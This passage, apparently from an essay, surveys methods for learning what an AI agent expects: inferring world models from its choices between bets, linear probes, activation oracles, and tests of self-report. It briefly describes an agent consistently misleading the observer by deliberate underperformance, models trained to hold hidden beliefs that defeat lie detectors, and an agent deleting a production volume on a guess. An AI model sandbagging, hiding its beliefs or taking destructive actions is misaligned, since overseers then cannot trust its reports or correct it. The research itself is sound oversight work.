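The method is much worse at recovering the probabilities of rare events. Suppose one restart in a thousand corrupts the disk. An optimal agent offered bets about the next 50 restarts will bet on no corruption, which is 95 percent likely. It would make the same choice if corruption were impossible, so the observer estimates the probability of corruption as zero. The choice would change only if the bets covered at least 693 restarts. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon or some tolerance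 for failure need not learn about rare transitions. But a supervisor may need to know about a rare disaster more than anything else about an action.

### Testing the method on imperfect agents

Real agents may be very good at some goals and very bad at others. If an agent always fails at even one achievable goal, its worst-case failure rate is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether the method still works for agents that do well only on average.

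The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. More experience made the agents better at deep goals, but agents at every level of training failed some goals completely.

The researchers used a simpler version of the bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the server, ten successful restarts in a row have a 0.6 percent chance, five failures in a row have a 1.0 percent chance, and six failures have a 0.4 percent chance. An optimal agent therefore bets on five failures over ten successes, but bets on the ten successes when the alternative is six failures. The observer takes the midpoint, 5.5, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^5.5, which gives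 P ≈ 0.602.

The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows.

| Largest run or depth setting | Agents trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The method recovered the environment fairly well from the experienced agents, even though they failed completely on some goals. The average error fell as the agents could handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

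Asking about longer runs soon stopped reducing the error, probably because most of what remained was error in the agents' own predictions. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent trained on 10,000 steps had tried each one about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. An agent trained on 500 steps had tried each combination about five times, which gives an average error of about 0.13. Both figures are close to those in the bottom row of the table.

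However, the agents in this experiment learned explicit world models from the recorded steps and used them to plan. The researchers hid these models from the extraction method. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the choices of an agent that plans with one. Only the theorem supports the claim that a model-free agent must also encode a model.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

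No method can recover predictions from the choices of a *myopic* agent, which pursues only the immediate outcomes of its actions. The error formula gives no bound for goals of depth one, because it divides by n − 1, which is then zero. That alone doesn't rule out a better method, so Richens and colleagues prove separately that none exists.

Suppose an agent always picks the action most likely to clear the fault at the next step, and it picks a restart rather than a restore. The observer learns that a restart is at least as likely to work as a restore. But restarting would also be optimal if both actions had the same probability of working, whatever that probability was. The same argument applies to every immediate goal the observer could set, so even a complete record of a perfect myopic agent's choices is compatible with any value of any single probability.

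A myopic agent may still have expectations. It might represent the figure 0.6 internally, but it needs only the ranking to choose well, so its choices reveal at most the ranking. Deeper goals reveal more because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes for the *same* action.

This result need not apply when the observer already knows some of the probabilities. Suppose the observer adds a button that clears the fault with a probability the observer sets and announces. An agent that expects restarts to work 60 percent of the time will restart when the button's probability is 50 percent and press the button when it is 70 percent. By varying this probability, the observer can find the agent's expectation from one-step choices. This only works if the agent believes the announced probability and the observer can build such a button.

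### Agents that randomise

The original theorem assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal.

An agent could reveal nothing by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets. It would take the better bet half the time, so it would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, whatever the true probabilities are. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 therefore needn't know anything about restarts. So Cifuentes requires the failure rate δ to be below 0.5, which forces the agent to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the bets is large enough.

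The observer then looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other bet. With N trials, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P)L / N ] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ]

For the restart, with 50 trials and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.119, compared with 0.073 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The observer also has to repeat each question many times, or read the probabilities directly from the agent's software, because one choice at each *k* no longer shows which bet the agent favours.

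Cifuentes also shows that competence at simpler goals is enough if the agent doesn't randomise. "At most 30 of the next 50" is short in English, but in the theorem's formal language the two bets together list every possible sequence of 50 successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ of them. The simpler goals each join just two sequences, such as "ten successes in a row or six failures in a row". With these goals and a failure rate below 0.5, the error also shrinks faster as the depth n grows, in proportion to (log n)/n.

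### Agents that can't see the true state

Agents often can't see everything that matters. The agent managing the server might see only the status page, which can be green while the fault remains. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomising agents still holds when the agent sees only signals like this, provided the goals concern the server's true state.

The result holds even if the agent's observations are always identical and it never knows what state the server is in, because the bets require hardly any skill after the first action. They have no deadline, so an agent that issued commands at random would eventually make all 50 restarts, and the proportion that worked would be the same as for any other agent. Only the choice between the bets requires judgement, and choosing well requires information about how often restarts work. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals penalised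 delay, since acting at random would no longer be good enough.

Randomising can even be necessary here. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent, where reaching the goal requires a different action in each. An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way gets stuck, whereas one that acts at random eventually reaches the goal.

An agent in this setting can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Someone else has to check the true state, and an observer who also relies on the status page may be unable to. Such an observer could give the agent goals about the page instead, such as "have at most *k* of the next 50 restarts turn the page green". But an agent can be optimal at those goals without knowing the true probabilities. For example, if the page were always green, every policy would do equally well. Cifuentes leaves open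 how much an observer can recover from such goals.

*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its future observations. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the full state.) The result assumes that the environment sometimes resets, which lets an observer recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. In the server example, the model would predict how often the page turns green after a restart.

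Recreating exactly the same history could take an enormous number of resets, so Goyal and Yadav accept histories that leave the agent with approximately the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error but reduces the number of samples exponentially.

An observer still can't learn from a model of the observations whether the agent knows that a repair was fake, because the page turns green whether the repair is real or fake. Finding out would require goals about the fault itself and some way for the observer to check the results.

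### Whose probabilities the method recovers

Suppose restoring the backup works 90 percent of the time, but the agent believes it works only 10 percent of the time. When offered bets on 50 restores, the agent switches at k = 5, so the observer calculates a success rate of 0.1. This matches the agent's belief but not the server's actual success rate. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees nothing when an agent's failure rate is close to 1, and an agent that bets on at most five successes when about 45 are likely will almost always lose.

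The switching point is therefore an estimate of how the server behaves if the observer assumes that the agent is competent, or of how the agent expects the server to behave if the observer assumes that the agent acts consistently on its own expectations. Richens and colleagues state their theorem in the first form, and say that they aim to recover the true dynamics rather than the agent's subjective model. But they also show that if δ measures how far the agent falls short by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound.

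An observer who wants to verify what an agent expects needs the second form, but that form assumes the agent has a model and acts on it, which is part of what the observer was trying to establish. The observer can't check this from the recovered figure alone, which would be 0.1 whether the agent was right about a bad backup or wrong about a good one. An independent measurement helps. If 45 out of 50 restores work on a copy of the server, the agent isn't competent at these bets, and 0.1 can be evidence only of what the agent expects.

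A problem specific to the first form is that competence is hard to measure. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating that policy's performance requires the probabilities the observer wants to recover. The researchers knew these probabilities because they had built the experiment's environment. Another observer could measure how often the agent wins its bets, but that would require carrying out the restarts, and several hundred restarts would already show how often they work. The method saves effort only if the observer has some other reason to trust the agent's competence.

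Richens and colleagues think the theorem could be useful in such cases, where an agent has surpassed its supervisors. They point out that AI systems can already make predictions in domains that nobody can model explicitly, and that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is an attractive property for supervision. But if the supervisors can't confirm the agent's competence, they can't be sure which of the two conclusions to draw.

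### Agents that are not trying to win the bet

The observer must also assume that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Suppose an agent restarts the server out of habit, whatever the goal. In the bets above, restarting stands for "at most *k*", so the agent appears to prefer that bet at every *k*, and the observer concludes that restarts never work. The observer can detect the habit by swapping the first actions, so that restarting stands for "more than *k*". The agent still restarts, which makes restarts appear to work every time. If the agent were choosing between the bets, the observer would get the same estimate under both arrangements.

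Swapping the actions won't expose an agent that misleads the observer consistently. An agent that expects restarts to work 60 percent of the time could switch at k = 10 under both arrangements, and the observer would calculate 20 percent. Deliberate underperformance like this violates the theorem's assumptions, but the observer couldn't detect it from the agent's first actions.

With a language-model agent, the observer would have to describe each bet in words and treat the agent's next command as its choice. An agent that had memorised 0.6 from a manual could work out the better bet by arithmetic and switch at exactly 30, but it might then ignore the figure when managing the real server. Its choices between artificial bets would then be no better evidence than its answer to a direct question. Bets that the agent makes during its ordinary work are more convincing, but that work rarely requires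 a choice between 29 and 30 successes.

### Actions that cannot be repeated

The theorem doesn't cover some of the actions that supervisors worry about most. It requires every state to be reachable from every other state, and the bets require the agent to return to the same situation repeatedly. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't return to the situation before the deletion, because it can't restore the data.

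The PocketOS agent deleted a volume that it had guessed held only test data. To recover that guess from the agent's choices, an observer would have needed a setting where someone could restore the volume after each deletion, such as a sandbox with periodic resets. But a sandbox can differ from the live system, so the agent's choices there may not reveal what it expects a live deletion to do.

Assuming that probabilities stay fixed causes similar trouble. If each restart wears the disk a little, the fiftieth restart is less likely to work than the first. A single switching point would then reflect a mixture of probabilities, and the agent's expectation for the *next* restart could be well above that point.

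### What it means for a policy to contain a model

A policy can encode a world model without containing anything that looks like one. For example, a policy could be a table with one row for each bet, listing "restore" for every *k* up to 29 and "restart" from 30 onwards. The number 0.6 isn't in the table, but anyone who knows what the bets are can calculate it from the choices. Richens and colleagues claim only that a capable agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

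This is a weaker sense of "world model" than some readers may expect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists other uses of the term, including video generators and learned simulators, and notes that people can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model. Whether an agent knows a figure that an observer can extract from its choices depends on what knowledge requires, which is a separate question.

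The claim is still stronger than some older ones, such as the *good regulator theorem*, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Its proponents then interpret that policy as a model, and many people take the theorem to show that anything that can control a system must be a model of it. If a policy counts as a model, then the rule "restart whatever happens" is a model of the server, though it contains no information about how often restarts work. The agent in the newer theorem can't follow such a rule, because it would lose too many of its bets.

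### Beliefs and values in the same choice

Economists and statisticians have long inferred beliefs from choices. The best-known result is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it assigns a utility to each outcome and a probability to each event, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The theorem also shows that the agent's preferences determine the probabilities, and determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit.

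A choice depends on both what an agent expects and what it wants. An agent that restarts the server may expect the restore to fail, or it may expect the restore to work but dislike losing the data saved since the last backup. A single choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Savage's theorem addresses this problem by using the agent's preferences between all the actions it could be offered, including gambles that would never come up in practice.

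Richens and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the agent its goal. They describe their method as the third in a family. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method works out a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of these to find the third, so an observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its world model can't rely on any of them.

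Savage's theorem also leaves open whether the agent has learned anything about its environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its actions at random. It may be possible to find probabilities and utilities that fit its behaviour, but choosing at random doesn't require a model of the world, so the fitted probabilities needn't correspond to anything the agent has learned.

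The newer method for subjective models needs weaker assumptions than Savage's. Savage requires a complete ranking of the available actions, whereas a policy reveals only the agent's top choice for each goal. Savage's axioms also require a consistency that most current AI systems lack, while the newer method works even if the agent plans imperfectly. But the observer has to know the agent's goal and be able to change it at will.

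### Watching an agent that has only one goal

Often an observer can only watch an agent work and can't change its goal, which reveals little about the agent's predictions. In the experiment's environment, an agent that responds to each of the 20 states with one of 5 actions follows one of 5²⁰ possible policies. Learning the entire policy gives the observer at most about 46 bits of information. The environment has up to 400 independent probabilities (100 combinations of state and action, each with up to five results whose probabilities add up to 1), so this is about a ninth of a bit per probability.

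On the server, an agent that only ever tries to clear the fault has two possible responses, so an observer can learn at most one bit of information from its policy, however long they watch.

Even a complete set of transition probabilities doesn't determine how an agent will behave when its environment changes. Richens and colleagues distinguish adapting to new goals, the subject of their theorem, from adapting to new environments. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that adapting to new environments requires a causal model. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

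Suppose the server's state includes whether its memory is full and whether a warning light is on, and the light is on exactly when the memory is full. An agent can achieve every goal as well as possible if it knows how likely each combination is to follow each action. It doesn't need to know whether full memory turns on the light or the light fills the memory, since the probabilities are the same either way. Two agents that disagreed about which causes the other could make identical choices in every bet the observer offered.

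Now suppose a technician cuts the wire to the light. An agent that has learned that full memory causes the warning can expect the memory to keep filling up while the light stays dark. An agent that has learned that the warning causes full memory may expect the memory to stay clear and put off the next restart. Even if the observer had already recovered every transition probability from both agents, they could still be unable to predict which agent would let the server fail.

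## Reading expectations from internal states

An agent with only one goal reveals little about its expectations through its choices, but an observer with access to its network can look for them there. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and revises that vector at each of its layers. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the model predicts the next token from a single final vector, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that vector. If an agent restarts a server because it expects the restart to work, its activations must carry that expectation in some form. But the numbers have no labels, so the observer has to work out what they represent.

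### How a probe works

In the server example, a restart clears every light fault but no severe one. To find out whether the agent can tell which restarts will work, an observer could order a restart at every failure for a while and train a probe.

1. Record the agent's activations at each failure, after it has read the error message but before it outputs anything. Later activations might reflect the result of the restart, or the agent's own words about it, instead of an expectation.
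2. Label each recorded vector with whether the restart worked, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the vector. A powerful classifier could work out the severity for itself, because the activations also encode the error message.
3. Test the classifier on failures it hasn't seen. With thousands of numbers to choose from, it can always find some that match the training labels by coincidence.
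4. Change the part of the activations that the classifier relies on, and see whether the agent chooses differently. Until then, the observer knows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it.

One of the simplest classifiers compares two averages. Let *w* be the average vector before successful restarts minus the average before failed ones, and let *μ* be the midpoint between them. The score of a new vector *h* is its distance from the midpoint in the direction of success:

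score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for successes and (1, 1) for failures. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), so a new vector (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The positive score predicts success. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

If an agent attempts each task several times, a probe can score well just by recognising easy tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) guards against this by putting all runs of a task in either the training set or the test set. It also measures how well a probe separates successful from failed runs of the *same* task, and uses random noise and shuffled labels as controls.

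Researchers usually grade these probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration. On the original server, every restart has the same 0.6 chance of working and nothing distinguishes the ones that will work, so no probe could be expected to get an AUROC above 0.5, even if the agent knew the success rate exactly. To recover the 0.6 from the agent's internal state, an observer would need activations from servers with different success rates and a probe that predicts the rate.

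### Predicting success before the first word

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the difference between averages to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They recorded activations at the last token of the question, before the model produced any output. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training each probe on trivia questions and testing it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a predictor whose only input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. These are the average AUROCs across the six models.

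| Type of question | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on most other questions, which suggests it had learned quirks of trivia questions. The probe generalized better, so the activations seem to contain information about what the particular model can answer. The probe also usually did better than the confidence the models stated when asked.

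The probe trained on trivia questions failed on word problems, which take several steps of reasoning, and training it on more trivia didn't help. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on word problems did noticeably better. The model's internal states therefore contained the information, but in a different direction from the one that predicts success at trivia.

Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions scored even lower than the ones the models got wrong, so the score seems to be related to the models' behavior. But for one model, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe that detected only how familiar a name was would produce the same pattern, even if the model didn't represent its chance of success.

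### Difficult for whom?

A probe that predicts a model's failures might be detecting how difficult people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 4,000 competition problems, rated for difficulty using secondary school students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict these ratings and another to predict how often a model solved each problem. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, and two versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

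The activations contained information about both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the actual values (1 means identical order) was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Both sets of probes beat predictors based on the problem's words or length. The probes for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did, so they weren't just measuring human difficulty.

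Part of the gap between the two correlations may come from noisy labels. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, it has a 59 percent chance of getting all five attempts right, so even a probe that predicted the true rates exactly would not correlate perfectly with the estimates. Noise is a weaker explanation for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts at each problem, because the correlation still reached only 0.64.

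More reasoning made success harder to predict. On a separate group of mathematics tests, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6 percent at low effort to 92.0 percent at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76, but the same change worsened predictions on the success-rate task. The model also wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is not a reliable sign that the model expects to fail.

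Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on programming problems, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.91, but didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. They used the mathematics probes to send each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one test, this matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70 percent lower cost. The saving shows that the information is valuable, but a separate program was using it.

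Probes can also predict whether an agent will fail a task with many steps. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained them on small models in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For one model in WebShop, the probe's AUROC for predicting eventual failure rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Some of that rise may reflect mistakes the agent had already made. In TextCraft, the same model's probe reached 0.81 in the first round, when it had less history to draw on.

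These probes predict whether a model will succeed at a whole task, which depends on its skill as well as on the world. Predicting the result of a single action requires labelled examples of that action. For restores, these examples may have to come from a copy of the server.

Another drawback of training a probe on outcomes is that it may learn to predict what will happen instead of what the agent expects. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that restarts clear severe faults. Its activations may still encode the fault's severity, which it read in the error message. The probe would use the severity to predict correctly that a restart will fail, while the agent expects it to succeed.

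### Asking the activations a question

A probe answers one question, and each new question needs new labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in English about another model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

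h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. In the server example, an observer could insert the agent's activations into an oracle and ask, "Does the agent expect the restart to work?"

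The oracle is a language model that knows about servers, so it can answer that question without reading any expectation. It might recover the error message from the activations and then give its own opinion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this is a serious problem for earlier decoders of the same type. On a common set of factual questions, a decoder for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 percent of the time when it received activations, and the same model was right just as often when it received only the original text. Good results on such questions don't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the text.

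A better test uses facts that the decoder wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods and sports, trained only the target model on these facts, and then gave it a person's name. The decoders never produced a correct answer. The researchers then trained only the decoders on facts of this kind. One decoder's answers matched these facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the matches could have been lucky guesses, but the higher figures suggest that the decoder was drawing on its own training.

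Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with real foods and sports assigned to invented people. Their oracles were trained only on the original model's activations, then answered questions about a copy that had learned the new facts. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. In another test, models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for reading internal states. The oracles extract some information from the activations, but they are usually wrong on these tests and answer even when they have little evidence.

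An observer could adapt this check to the server by training one copy of the agent where restarts usually work and another where they usually fail, then showing both the same error message. An oracle that reads expectations should give different answers for the two copies. If it gives the same answer, it is probably relying on the message.

Later work addresses some of the oracles' other weaknesses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle a two-way question in both orders, so that a preference for the option mentioned last cancels out. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. When an auditor can list the possible answers, as with "work" and "fail", they recommend measuring how strongly the oracle favours each one.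 When the oracle answers freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated estimate. An oracle's failure to mention something is weaker evidence, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, the activations may contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are trained with a check on their descriptions of activations. One network describes an activation in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward for both networks as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −4 for one pointing the opposite way, so a description that ignores the activation should score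 badly.

A description can identify an activation and still contain false claims. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one to four claims falsified in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the original activation. Training therefore does little to make the describing network choose correctly between "expects the restart to work" and "expects the restart to fail", which is the difference the observer cares about.

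### Information that the agent may not use

Even a correct reading of the activations may describe information that has no effect on the agent's choices. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect from an agent's internal states whether a task needs a tool, even when the agent fails to act accordingly. The agent used tools more efficiently once the researchers used the probe's output to write the beginning of its response.

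*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a tool is needed and whether the model is about to call one. Separating expectation from decision also makes sense for the server. If an agent restarts it exactly when a restart will work, a probe for "the restart will work" may actually detect the agent's decision to restart. Ordering a restart at every failure doesn't solve this, because the agent may still represent what it would have chosen. The observer needs cases where expectation and decision differ, such as faults that either a restart or a less disruptive action would clear.

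A probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell whether a model was processing a true or false statement, and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned which words tend to occur together would fail in this way.

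In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid truth labels by looking for a feature whose values were consistent between a statement and its negation. This method also proved fragile, because many features other than truth are consistent in this sense, including whether most Westerners believe a statement.

### Four standards for "the restart will work"

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures to propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

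*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. For probabilities, they suggest checking this with a strictly proper scoring rule. An observer could let the agent watch several hundred restarts on each of several servers, then compare the probability decoded for each server with that server's success rate. The test should include servers whose manuals give bad advice, to rule out that the probe is reading a feature like "the manual recommends restarting". Beliefs can be false, but the observer needs some cases where the agent's belief is predictable in order to test the probe. Once the probe is reliable, the observer can use it to look for false beliefs.

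If a probe reads 0.6 from "the restart will work", it should read about 0.4 from "the restart will fail" and from "the fault will survive the restart". It should read no more than 0.6 from "the restart will work and the backup is intact". An observer can check this *coherence* without knowing how often restarts work. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured were rarely exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so. Coherence alone is weak evidence that the probe reads the agent's own expectation, because the readings could be just as coherent if they tracked what an engineer would expect. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns a similar confusion between the truth and an evaluator's opinion of it.

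*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A probe trained on restarts should also decode the agent's expectations about restores, and ideally about deleting a volume, where nobody wants to collect training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard mainly because it makes a representation useful to an observer. An agent could track the truth differently for each subject, but a probe would then be unreliable on any subject where the observer hadn't already tested it.

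The evidence for uniformity is mixed. The trivia probes worked on cities and simple sums but not on word problems. Similarly, Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

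*Use* requires the representation to affect the agent's behaviour as a belief would. To test this, the observer leaves the error message unchanged and pushes the activations towards "the restart will fail". Suppose the agent wants to clear the fault and expects a restart to succeed with probability 0.6 and restoring the backup to succeed with probability 0.1. Lowering the restart's probability to 0.3 should not change the agent's choice, because restarting still looks better. Lowering it to 0.05 should make the agent restore the backup. A random push of the same size should not have this effect.

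Such a switch could also happen if the observer suppressed the restart command directly, without changing any expectation. Giving the agent the opposite goal would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose engineers want to study the fault, so they tell the agent to choose the action *less* likely to clear it. The agent would normally restore the backup. If the push lowers its expectation for the restart to 0.05, it should now restart instead, whereas suppressing the command would make it restart less often under either goal.

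Researchers have done simpler versions of this test. In one, Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations along a candidate direction for truth and checked whether this changed its answers about whether statements were true. The main results on predicting a model's success before it answers are correlations, so they don't show whether the models use the information the probes found. Intervening requires control of the network while it runs. PocketOS could not have run such a test on its own agent, because Anthropic keeps the parameters of the model it was using private.

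## Whether a self-report draws on the agent's own states

An observer who can't read an agent's network can still ask the agent what it expected. The PocketOS agent, for instance, said afterwards that it had guessed what its deletion would affect. An agent can answer correctly by accessing the state that led it to act, or by working out a likely explanation from the log and from what it has read about coding agents. Any other model with the same log could work out that explanation too, so the agent's answer is better evidence than another model's only if the agent draws on the state that led it to act.

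Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to look for signs in your behaviour.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

If a model has privileged access to how it tends to behave, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even one trained on examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Looking Inward*.

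1. Record how the first model answers a large number of prompts.
2. Train that model on about 30,000 questions about its own answers. For example, if it completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct reply to "What would be the second character of your response?" is "u".
3. Train a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the *first* model's answers.
4. Question both about prompts from datasets that the training left out, and compare their replies with what the first model actually does.

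Other questions asked whether the model would answer with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4 also had an advantage at predicting itself, but the older GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. Extra data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

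Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions about itself would change too. They further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about how its own answers would change. On prompts where its behaviour had shifted, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. A model relying on a memorised description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

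The advantage disappeared on other tasks. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), also tested whether Llama 70B could predict if it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5 percent. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in under pressure, which matters more to a supervisor than the second character of a word.

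Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, starting to compute their answer to the quoted prompt and then reading off a property of that answer. This would explain the failures with reviews and stories, which are too long to simulate before replying. An agent that simulates its next command can report that it would restart the server, but it can't learn from the simulation whether the restart would work.

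### Comparing a model with its near twin

GPT-4o may predict Llama's answers badly just because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that every model resembles itself more than any other. A model that used its own answer as its prediction for every model would therefore predict itself best, even with no access to its own states. Ruling this out requires comparing the model's self-predictions with those of another model that is as similar to it as possible.

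They compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways:

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Meta = log P("1") − log P("2"), after asking which sentence is better

*Direct* measures which sentence the model is more likely to produce, and *Meta* measures how it answers when asked. If model A introspects, its *Meta* scores should track its own *Direct* scores more closely than they track those of a very similar model, B. Song and colleagues therefore correlated A's *Meta* scores with B's *Direct* scores for every pair, adjusted for the similarity of their *Direct* scores, and checked whether the correlation was still higher when A and B were the same model.

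They found none. The correlation was never above 0.25, even within a single model, although the models answered the grammar questions well. A simpler experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also showed no boost.

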